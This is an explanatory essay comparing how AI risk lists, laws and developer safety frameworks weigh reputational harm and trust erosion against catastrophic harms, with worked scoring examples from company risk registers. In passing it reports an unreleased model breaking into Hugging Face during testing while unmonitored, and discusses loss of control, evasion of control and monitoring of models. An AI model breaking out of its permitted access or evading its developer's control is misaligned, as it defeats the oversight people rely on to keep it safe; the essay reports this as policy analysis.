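# How mixing reputational and catastrophic harms in one AI risk list affects what gets tested and funded

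## What a risk list is and which harms are at issue

A risk list is an official set of named risks that a government or company uses to decide what to assess, test or pay for. Company risk registers, national risk assessments and the safety frameworks of AI developers are risk lists. Some lists are mixed, meaning that they include reputational damage or loss of public trust as entries at the same level as mass death.

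Such a list might include both a chatbot scandal and a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Burke's *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler on the social platform X, and that xAI began removing the posts after complaints from users and the Anti-Defamation League. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI then apologised and blamed an update containing "deprecated code", which had left Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users. One risk tier in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers a model that gives a person with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

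Once both entries have the same rank, someone has to compare them, because they go before the same committee and draw on the same staff and test budget. Scandals are frequent and hurt the organisation that keeps the list, while a weapon would mostly hurt people outside it and may never exist, so a shared list could shift effort towards scandals. A shared list could also be harmless, or even help, since a careless update that embarrasses a company may expose weak controls that matter for worse failures. Most of the evidence that a list's composition changes behaviour comes from fields outside AI, such as company risk management, bank supervision and experiments on judgement, so the effect for AI lists is largely an inference.

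### Four harms under one word

People use "reputational" for at least four harms, and different people bear each of them.

The plainest harm is damage to the developer's own reputation. In January 2024 the delivery firm DPD's chatbot called itself useless and DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. Fortune (2024) covered this episode and a much costlier one from February 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard made a mistake about the James Webb telescope in a promotional video and Google lost $109 billion in share value in a day. Fortune (2023) reported that the share price had fallen nearly 8% by midday. Investors may have been revising their view of Google's place in the AI market as much as punishing one error, but shareholders bore the loss either way.

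Damage to another person's good name is a separate harm. The law calls it defamation when it comes from a false statement of fact. During the Grok episode, the chatbot insulted Polish politicians and President Erdoğan of Turkey. According to Maginative, Poland announced that it would report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content. A private citizen had to state publicly that she had not written a hurtful post that users had flagged to Grok; the account behind it merely shared her name. This harm falls first on the person named, but the developer may later have to pay for it in court, which is one reason a company might classify it as a risk to its own reputation.

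A third meaning is loss of public confidence in institutions or in information. Voters may stop believing an honest vote count, or viewers may dismiss a genuine recording because they have seen so many fakes. This harms the whole public, including people who have never used a chatbot.

Loss of confidence in AI systems themselves is a different harm, which affects people who give up a tool that would have helped them and careful developers who lose customers because of a rival's failure. Lawmakers tend to treat this confidence as something to build. The California Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented Senate Bill 53, the state's main law on advanced AI, as helping to build public trust when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it.

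Here, "reputational harm" means only a loss of standing by an identifiable party, whether a developer, government or individual. "Trust erosion" means a fall in the public's confidence in institutions, information or AI. A single event can cause both. Grok's posts damaged the reputations of xAI and other people, and they may have lowered confidence in chatbots generally. However, the Anti-Defamation League's main complaint was that the posts would encourage antisemitism. Encouraging antisemitism harms Jewish people rather than anyone's reputation, so a register with one line for "reputational damage" could miss it.

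### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's attitude towards something, while trustworthiness is whether that thing is in fact reliable, honest or competent. Either can change without the other, which makes erosion of trust harder to score than deaths or financial losses.

One disclosure from August 2026 concerned an unreleased OpenAI model that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on the model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. A reader who trusted OpenAI less after learning this had corrected a mistaken belief. The disclosure harmed OpenAI's reputation, but it is hard to name anything the reader lost. A fall in undeserved trust may be no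 harm at all, and may protect people who would otherwise have relied on something unsafe.

A loss of trust is a harm when the trust was warranted, as when people reject an accurate warning. Anyone scoring "loss of trust" therefore needs to know how much trust the institution or system deserved as well as how far confidence fell. An opinion poll measures only the fall. But even a deserved loss of trust can do damage if people then ignore an unreliable agency when it happens to be right, and in an emergency people could die as a result.

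California's legislature did not make this distinction in its findings for SB 53, which declared that public trust would benefit from access to information about advanced AI. That is true if the information is reassuring, but disclosure that exposes poor practice should reduce trust, and it will still have served its purpose.

### How large a catastrophe is

"Catastrophic harm" here means harm above a stated, very high threshold, usually measured in deaths or money. Thresholds differ so much that the term is of little use unless the threshold is given.

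SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive of AI policy documents, draws the line at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that does over $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
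- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature counted intangible property as property but expressly excluded lost share value. A drop in share value like Google's in 2023, which was more than a hundred times the money threshold, would therefore not count toward it.

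The threshold of 50 people is recent. An earlier draft of California's bill set it at more than 100, according to a State Assembly bill analysis. New York also lowered its threshold, from death or serious injury to 100 or more people in the original RAISE Act to more than 50 in the amended version, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

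OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its governance framework, written to meet the California law and its European counterpart, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its older internal policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose the higher threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. That definition may change, because the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the policy. It was still applying the existing version on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the policy's critical level for cybersecurity.

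Researchers have set an even higher threshold for deaths, but not for financial losses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 AI risks over three rounds and saw each other's anonymous answers between rounds. For this panel, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms.

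| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property damage or losses |
| OpenAI, preparedness policy | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion in losses |

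An accident that killed 60 people could count as catastrophic under the California law, but on the expert panel's scale it would be only "substantial", two levels below the top. The two definitions also weigh financial losses against casualties differently. Dividing the financial threshold by the human one gives about $20 million per casualty in the California law and $100,000 per death in the expert study. Neither the legislators nor the researchers offered these ratios as a price on life, but anyone who applies either definition treats its two thresholds as equally bad and so accepts an implied trade-off between them.

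### From naming to testing

A risk list is made and used in five stages. Someone chooses which harms to include. Assessors score each one, usually for likelihood and severity, then combine the scores into a ranking or a total. Managers consider that ranking when they allocate attention and money. Evaluators build tests for the entries that won support, and the results inform the next round of scores. In practice, the process is less orderly and the stages overlap. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, instead divide the process into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. They use "evaluation" to mean judging whether a risk is acceptable, rather than testing a model.

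What goes on a risk list depends largely on how its makers define risk. Ziosi and colleagues contrast two international standards. ISO 31000, written for organisations of every kind, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Most companies aim to keep a good reputation, so under this definition a scandal belongs on the list, as does a fatal accident. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, which excludes a company's embarrassment. Ziosi and colleagues give Guide 51 priority for advanced AI. A company that extends its ordinary risk register to cover AI can therefore produce a mixed list without anyone deciding that scandals and deaths are comparable.

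Scoring rests on two quantities. Likelihood is the chance that a harm occurs within some period, and severity is its size if it does. Their product is the expected loss:

expected loss = probability × size of loss

Suppose a developer estimates a 90% chance of a $20 million scandal next year and a 0.1% chance that its model will contribute to an attack causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $18 million from the scandal and $100 million from the attack, so the attack is the larger risk even though it will almost certainly not happen. This comparison works only because both harms are measured in dollars. To compare a scandal with deaths, someone must first decide how large a scandal would be as bad as a given number of deaths.

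Many organisations avoid such figures and instead rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5. Unlike dollars or deaths, these ratings are ordinal, meaning they give an order but not the distances between levels. A severity of 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying ordinal ratings as if they were measurements can therefore reverse a ranking. If the developer rates the scandal 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity, and the attack 1 and 5, the products are 10 and 5, which makes the scandal look twice as serious as the attack.

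Averages on an ordinal scale can also hide differences in the chance of catastrophic harm. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave dangerous AI capabilities and competitive races between developers the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5, but put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second. The margins of error overlap, so the gap may be partly noise. The researchers also warn that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which shares the top level with a million deaths, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

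### What a test of an AI system can measure

An AI evaluation is a structured test of a model, or of a model together with its safeguards. The most common type in safety work is the capability test. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in software or correcting a failed laboratory procedure, and compare its performance with a level fixed in advance. OpenAI says its tests measure proxies for risk. A poor result helps rule out a dangerous capability, while a strong one prompts further work, including red-teaming, in which experts try to draw out harmful behaviour. The company also treats any single result as a lower bound, because the same model may later perform better with better tools or prompting, which makes a poor result less reassuring.

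For weapons, what matters is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. An uplift study measures this directly by giving similar tasks to people with the model and people without it. Capability tests and uplift studies can both finish before release, when the developer can still hold the model back.

Trust erosion calls for a different method, because a laboratory test can show whether a model persuades a reader but not whether a country loses faith in its courts. A field study of social effects follows people or institutions in ordinary life. Researchers might track confidence in elections in regions where AI-written propaganda circulated and in similar regions where it did not. They need a system already in use, a fair comparison group and enough time for opinions to change, and they have to separate the model's influence from the effects of other news.

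OpenAI's framework reflects this difference. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. It is still at an early stage of doing this for harmful manipulation, which includes election interference, and it argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing beforehand. Embarrassing output is far easier to check before release, since a tester can ask a chatbot about Hitler and read the reply.

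## Which harms current AI risk lists put together

Published AI risk lists follow two main designs. Some sort harms by cause or topic. These lists tend to mix reputational and catastrophic harms, because one cause, such as a person misusing a chatbot, can lead to anything from an insulting picture to a nerve agent. Others include only harms above a certain size, which keeps weapons and loss of control separate from everyday failures. Ziosi and colleagues place this choice in the planning stage of risk management, before risks are identified. In their account, this is when an organisation decides which impacts to emphasise and how much risk to accept.

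None of the main public lists has an entry for damage to a developer's own reputation, which is left to companies' internal registers. The harms listed alongside weapons are erosion of trust, related harms such as false information and manipulation, and damage to the reputations of people outside the company. The broadest lists impose no obligations, while several of the narrow ones can delay a model's release.

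### Lists sorted by cause or topic

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one of the most thoroughly mixed lists in July 2024. The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists twelve risks. One is easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Others are confident falsehoods by chatbots, hateful content, environmental damage, copyright infringement and abusive imagery, which includes sexual images of real adults made without their consent. Another, "information integrity", covers large-scale disinformation, and NIST gives disinformation's effect on trust in public institutions as an example of a harm that builds up slowly.

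NIST lists its twelve risks alphabetically, which is why CBRN weapons come first. It does not rank or score them. It suggests that organisations may wish to divide their resources by severity and likelihood, but leaves them to compare the risks themselves.

The profile omits loss of control. NIST limited the profile to risks with an empirical evidence base at the time of writing and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. But it applied this rule unevenly, because it included weapons uplift largely as a future possibility. Its discussion of weapons begins with what generative AI may enable "in the future" and then reports research in which chatbots gave minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine.

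The profile is voluntary, and its suggested actions mostly address four topics that NIST's public working group considered: governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (recording where a picture or text came from). Provenance mainly helps with the entries on false and abusive content, since it lets people recognise fakes but does little to stop someone from making a pathogen. This is a small sign of how a mixed list can direct effort, although the choice of topics may owe more to what the working group knew how to do than to the list.

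Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, review the science of AI risk for governments and sort the risks by how they arise. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises their three categories:

- malicious use, which runs from crime and manipulation to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
- malfunctions, which include both unreliable systems and possible loss of control;
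- systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

The malfunctions category spans the widest range of severity. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists made-up information, faulty code and misleading medical advice among the category's ordinary failures. The category covers both a chatbot inventing a court ruling, which professionally embarrasses the lawyer who cites it, and systems that nobody can stop.

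Reliability problems and loss of control may share causes, which is a good reason to list them together. Inside Privacy reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could make reliability problems worse because people have less time to step in before a mistake does harm. An organisation that studies why its agents make small, unnoticed errors may also learn something about how it could lose control of them. Grouping harms by cause helps people look for remedies, but it is much less useful for deciding which failure deserves the larger budget.

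Bengio and colleagues describe lost trust, along with slower adoption of AI, as something that misuse, malfunctions and systemic disruption can all cause, rather than as a separate risk. This avoids counting the same harm twice, once as a cyberattack and again as the loss of confidence that follows it. Their report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources points out in *International AI safety report 2026*, so including a risk in the report does not directly trigger any action.

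China's official list also covers both kinds of harm. A national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. It divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and knock-on effects on society. It covers loss of human control and misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as false information and disruption to employment. The framework is guidance, and developers' legal duties come from separate regulations. A narrower Chinese document, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, was written outside government departments. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy, published version 2.0 in July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

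Readers of an unranked list of AI risks have to rank the risks themselves, so they could accept the same list and still spend very different sums on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a May 2026 briefing for US policymakers, accompanies a joint report with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The briefing lists manipulation of information through synthetic media alongside cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, military escalation, and AI that humans cannot control. It then describes how three groups would respond to AI-assisted cyberattacks. People who regard AI as mostly hype would consider the danger overrated. Those who see AI as a normal technology would expect better defences to contain it over a couple of decades, and those who expect superintelligence would want a revolutionary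 approach to regulation.

A single entry can also combine harms of different sizes. *Unmitigated?* (2026) examines how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks. Its category for AI with dangerous capabilities covers weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, cyberattacks and self-replication when these increase the potential for mass harm. The company passages quoted under it include one about a model that acquires resources to run copies of itself and one about automated AI research that speeds up weapons development. A company worried only about persuasion and one worried only about nerve agents could both fall under this heading, so the heading alone would not show which danger a company had in mind.

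### Lists limited to severe harms

Developers' own safety frameworks are mostly narrow by design. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveyed them in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The report describes them as methods for managing potential large-scale risks to public safety and national security, and explains why they cover only select domains. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers. All twelve policies are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections.

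Unlike entries in NIST's profile, entries in these frameworks have thresholds. A threshold describes something a model can do, which testers can check before anyone is harmed, and it comes with a response the developer has chosen in advance. NIST's "Information integrity" entry doesn't specify a capability to test for or a response.

California's SB 53 covers only the three routes to catastrophe described earlier: weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or serious crimes, and evasion of control. It has no entry for manipulation or trust. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing these risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. It does not prescribe specific tests or a score that would bar a model from release.

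The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is harder to classify. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that follows the Code, has developers examine the four and then any additional risks specific to their models. The EU's AI Act, the law behind the Code, defines systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Trust erosion could therefore count as one of the additional risks, but only if a developer identified it.

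The Code requires signatories to set clear, measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for every systemic risk they identify, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares developers' policies with the Code. This standard is hard to meet for manipulation, because there is no agreed unit for measuring damage to public opinion. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, and developers can use the Code to show that they comply with them.

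OpenAI keeps two different risk lists. Its preparedness policy of April 2025 tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI's ability to speed up AI research. Its governance framework, published on May 28, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), covers the Code's four risks. Three of these have three risk tiers each, but harmful manipulation has none. OpenAI describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. It still treats the preparedness policy as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

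The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a fourth area that combines automated AI research with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Manipulation qualifies only where misuse could reasonably result in large-scale harm. Google handles lesser risks through other policies, so a chatbot's insulting remark would not be an entry in this framework.

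Two other developers leave manipulation out. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* focuses on chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025 and since revised, set formal thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, and kept cyberattacks under review without a threshold.

| List | Harms related to trust | Catastrophic harms | What an entry triggers |
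|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, generative AI profile, July 2024 | Disinformation, chatbot falsehoods, abusive images | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks | Voluntary actions |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Manipulation, unreliable output | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Nothing |
| China's framework 2.0, September 2025 | False information | CBRN weapons, loss of control | Guidance only |
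| Federation of American Scientists, May 2026 | Manipulated information | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, escalation, loss of control | Nothing |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Harmful manipulation | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Duty to assess, and to reduce unacceptable risk |
| California's SB 53 | None | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes, evasion of control | Duty to publish and follow a framework |
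| OpenAI, preparedness policy, April 2025 | None | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Testing, then safeguards before release or during development |
| OpenAI, governance framework, May 2026 | Manipulation, without tiers | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | No release while remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Google, April 2026 | Manipulation | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and misalignment | Testing, then a condition on release |

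Only SB 53, OpenAI's preparedness policy and the policies of Meta and Anthropic exclude trust-related harms entirely. The EU Code and Google's framework rank manipulation equally with weapons, but they include only severe forms of it. Manipulation is also a separate harm from trust erosion, and either can occur without the other. For example, a campaign could change millions of votes without lowering anyone's confidence in elections.

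### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

OpenAI's preparedness policy requires adequate safeguards before release for any model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked area. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and the policy calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee.

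Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a High rating triggers different requirements in different areas. In biology, it requires security controls and protection against misuse. In cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against a misaligned model if OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. In self-improvement, it requires only security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that only cybersecurity triggers protection against misalignment and that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. On this view, the action a rating requires matters more than the category a danger is listed under.

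That gap became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also imposed its strictest security rules on work involving Astra and monitored all use of the model with tools. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored systems. Astra then became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical.

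The Hugging Face breach was the other reason for the slowdown, so the effect of the Critical rating alone is unclear. Even so, the episode is direct evidence that an entry with a threshold can redirect a leading developer's staff and computing power within weeks. A finding about manipulation could not have triggered the same response under OpenAI's rules, because the company had set no threshold for manipulation. In late September OpenAI was still turning its practices into a general standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks.

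Google also places conditions on release. It assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. If the model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google can release it only after judging, with a supporting safety case, that its protections have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Google may consider what other public models can do when making this judgement. If rivals offer similar abilities with few protections, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk.

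This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every company applied it, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI has a similar provision with restrictions. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a system, announce publicly that it is adjusting its own safeguards, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival.

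### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's list

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first preparedness policy, from December 2023, along with cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. It allowed the release only of models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. A "high" rating for persuasion could therefore have blocked a release, just as a "high" rating for weapons could. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category, along with the limit it had placed on releases.

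The new version tracked a capability only if the risk it created met five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could meet the policy's definition of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths.
- **Net new:** the same outcome was not achievable at that scale or cost, or by that kind of attacker, with the tools of 2021.
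- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet its criteria, without specifying which ones it failed. The company argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It pointed to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI content. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described the whole revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

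The severity and speed criteria are the most likely to exclude loss of trust. Its harm can't be measured in deaths, and it usually builds through many small events that a society could in principle correct. Propaganda existed long before 2021, but the "net new" criterion would still allow it if AI made it much cheaper. A list built on these five criteria will favour sudden, countable harms. That follows from OpenAI's aim of reserving its strongest measures for the largest dangers, but a slow harm could become very large without ever qualifying.

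Critics thought OpenAI was wrong to downgrade persuasion as a risk. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI who founded a group that detects political deepfakes, told Fortune that the decision made little sense when language models were becoming more persuasive. The decision may also be inconsistent with how OpenAI treats AI self-improvement, which does not kill anyone directly. OpenAI tracks it because a rapid acceleration in capabilities could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. A critic could argue that mass persuasion might also lead indirectly to a stolen election or a war. OpenAI's best reply is that it is easier to measure whether a model speeds up research than whether it endangers a democracy.

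Difficulty of measurement can also push a catastrophic harm down a risk list. In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the tracked list to a lower tier of "research categories", which did not include persuasion. It explained that weapons development requires scarce materials and secret knowledge, and that nobody can study it fully outside a classified setting. OpenAI committed to developing better threat models and tests for the research categories, and promised to consult the US government before taking further action on nuclear risks.

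OpenAI put manipulation back on its list of risks in its May 2026 governance framework, which it wrote partly to satisfy the EU Code. The company still preferred to monitor for manipulation after release. A regulator can therefore get a harm restored to a developer's list, but an entry without a threshold may change little about what the developer tests.

### Google adds manipulation

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, made the opposite choice in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's revision. It added harmful manipulation to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* out of concern that models could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. It said the addition grew out of its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

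Much of the disagreement comes from how the companies define severity. OpenAI's policy gives figures for deaths and money, but damage to democracy is hard to express in either. Google refers to large-scale harm without a figure, which allows it to include manipulation but makes it harder for an outsider to check whether a model has crossed the line. Influence campaigns depend on accounts, audiences and distribution, so a laboratory test of the model may reveal little. This is essentially OpenAI's argument for its own approach, and it is also the case against Google's addition of manipulation.

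The April 2026 version of Google's framework further separated manipulation from some other risks. It introduced "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for harms that are significant but less than severe. Google set them for CBRN weapons and for automated AI research and misalignment. Manipulation and cyberattacks have only the higher threshold so far, although Google may add lower ones.

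### Governments narrow their lists

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Supporters could argue that a small public body should do the work it has unusual access and expertise for. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected to leaving out bias. People already encounter biased systems when they apply for jobs or benefits, and a public body that stops studying bias will produce less evidence about it.

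The new remit separates harms by kind more than by size. Fraud, for example, is a security matter, though most frauds are far from catastrophic. The change did not prevent the institute from publishing a broader list. ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report* identifies the institute as the publisher of the review by Bengio and colleagues, which has sections on unreliable systems and the labour market. A government can therefore use one list to understand AI's risks and a shorter one to decide what its own staff should test.

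In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework, citing the protection of free speech as a reason. It kept national security risks such as cyberattacks and weapons as a priority, and directed the government to evaluate advanced models for them.

The free-speech argument has some merit, because officials who define misinformation may press companies to suppress lawful opinions, and a federal agency's definition carries weight even in a voluntary document. But a disinformation campaign does the same damage whether or not NIST names it. Smaller organisations that rely on NIST's list instead of writing their own would lose a reminder to check for such campaigns, though the profile never legally required them to.

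The July 2024 profile is still available from NIST. It lists "information integrity" among its twelve risks, and its definition of that risk still refers to misinformation and disinformation campaigns. In May 2026, ten months after the White House's instruction, OpenAI still cited the NIST framework as an influence on its own approach.

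## Scoring reputation and deaths on one scale in company risk registers

Companies were comparing scandals with fatal accidents long before anyone made lists of AI risks. They do it through enterprise risk management, which means managing all of an organisation's risks together instead of leaving each one to a separate department. A standard guide is *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) by COSO, a committee sponsored by five American accounting and finance associations. Two of its arguments for a company-wide view also favour a single register. First, a risk can start in one part of an organisation and do its damage in another, so no department sees all of it. Second, money and staff are limited. COSO suggests that "every risk could be considered a request for resources", and managers have to compare these requests before deciding which to grant. According to the University of Montana's summary,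 *COSO ERM Framework Overview*, the organisation ranks its risks by severity in light of its risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to accept.

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the text of ISO 31000, likewise offers a common approach to any type of risk in any industry. It ties risk to an organisation's own objectives, so a stranger's death counts directly only if public safety is one of those objectives. Otherwise the death counts only through its effects on the company, such as a lawsuit, a fine or bad press.

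### What one row of a consequence table equates

Ranking unlike harms requires a common scale. Many organisations build one with a consequence table, which defines each level of severity for each kind of harm. UMass' *Risk Assessment*, a 2023 table from the University of Massachusetts, has four levels and covers six kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Reputation | Life safety | Lost revenue or added expense |
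|---|---|---|---|
| 4, high | Bad national publicity, or effects lasting years on two or more critical groups | Life-altering injuries, up to the deaths of many people | More than 15% |
| 3, medium | Bad local press, or effects lasting under a year on a critical group | Major injury, or at least one death | 5–10% |
| 2, low | Known on campus, or short-term effects on a less critical group | Several minor injuries | 1–5% |
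| 1, negligible | Contained within a department, or limited effects on less critical groups | One minor injury | Below a set sum |

In the top row, rated 4, bad national publicity has the same severity as the deaths of many people. In the next row, rated 3, bad local press has the same severity as at least one death. An accident that kills one person and makes only the local news therefore rates lower than a story that hurts nobody but reaches the national press.

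The university almost certainly does not value lives this way. Whoever wrote the table may have meant only that senior managers should hear about everything in the top row, which is reasonable. The implied trade-off matters once someone copies the 4 into a register, drops the description and ranks risks by the number.

The reputation column also largely measures how far a story spreads rather than what people lose because of it, so a false rumour and a justified exposé could get the same rating.

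Oil and gas companies often use a similar table with columns for people, environment, assets and reputation. In typical versions, the top row lists several deaths alongside international damage to the company's reputation. Because that row has no upper limit, a blowout that kills ten workers rates the same as one that kills two hundred, and both can rate the same as an international boycott.

Organisations often want one register to cover many kinds of harm. They use consequence tables with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell carries a priority such as low, medium or high. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, quote guidance from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) that a matrix should handle clinical, safety, financial and reputational risks. They also quote an ISO standard's list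 of the method's limitations, which includes the difficulty of combining or comparing levels of risk for different categories of consequences, as a mixed register must.

### Taking the highest rating and multiplying by likelihood

A register usually needs one score for each risk, so assessors reduce the ratings in several columns to a single severity rating and then combine that rating with likelihood.

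A common way to combine ratings for different kinds of impact is to keep the highest. ProtectUK's *Stage 2* (2024), guidance from a British counter-terrorism service for businesses, has users rate each threat on up to seven kinds of impact and adopt the highest result. In its example, an attack contaminates food and kills customers, and the assessor considers loss of life, prosecution, damage to reputation and lost profits. Several of the ratings are "major" and none is higher, so the overall impact is "major".

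Using only an event's highest rating avoids double counting. An attack that poisoned customers would also ruin the company's reputation, but it gets one rating instead of a sum of two. The reputation column makes no difference to an event that already has the top rating for deaths. It changes the result only when an event's reputational rating is higher than all its others, and such events are mostly scandals. Adding a reputation column to an existing table can therefore give scandals the same rating as disasters.

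Many organisations score a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact. Fleming College, in Canada, rates each from 1 to 5, so the maximum score is 25. Its impact table has columns for finance, compliance, people, reputation and operations. The "people" column covers the loss of key staff and the morale of the rest. Physical safety appears only under operations, where the top level combines a complete shutdown with widespread danger to staff or visitors.

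Suppose an organisation using this scale faces two risks this year. A scandal that would cost $5 million has a 60% chance of happening, and an accident that would kill 200 people has a 0.5% chance. Comparing the two in money requires a value per life, as some national risk assessments also do. This example uses $10 million.

| | Scandal | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Size of loss | $5 million | 200 deaths, or $2 billion |
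| Chance in a year | 60% | 0.5% |
| Impact rating | 5 | 5 |
| Likelihood rating | 4 | 1 |
| Score | 20 | 5 |
| Expected loss | $3 million | $10 million |

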